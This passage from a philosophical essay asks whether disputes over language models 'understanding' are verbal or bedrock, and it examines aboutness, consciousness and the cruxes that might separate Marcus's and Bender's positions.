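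A better case for bedrock starts from the idea that thoughts are *about* things. Suppose Bender, Goldstein and Levinstein stop using "understand", then "mean", "refer", "represent" and "about". They agree that coconuts caused people to write the texts, that training selected a certain internal state because it helped with questions about coconuts, and that altering the state changes the answers. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough for the state to concern coconuts, and Bender thinks something is missing. They have no other terms in which to state their disagreement, much like the Kantian and the consequentialist after they gave up "right" and "ought". Chalmers expects that some philosophers would count such states as bedrock.

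His example of the car counts against this, because people who agree on everything except whether something is a car are probably just arguing about the word. Aboutness is perhaps less like a car than rightness is, but philosophers have offered detailed accounts of it in terms of causes, functions and use, and the disputes above show how much one can say in those terms. Someone who claims that aboutness requires something more should be able to say what difference the extra thing makes. The most plausible answer is that there is something it is like to grasp a meaning, and that a language model has no such experience. This may well be a bedrock disagreement, but it is about consciousness, and the parties can state it using that word.

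So "understanding" is probably not a bedrock concept, although some of what people mean by it may be. To find out which part matters to someone, one can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change their position. Marcus's crux is fairly clearly whether a chatbot's good explanations reliably go with good performance, including on strange new cases. If they did, he would lose his main reason for denying that it understands.

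Bender's crux is harder to find. If a text-only system passed all of Marcus's tests and could talk someone through building a coconut catapult, and she still denied that it understood, one could ask what she thought followed from its lack of understanding. She might say that nobody is accountable for what it says, that it has no experience of anything, or that it will eventually make a mistake no person would make. People can argue about any of these claims. But if she thought that nothing followed, it would be hard to say what she was denying, other than that the word "understand" applies.
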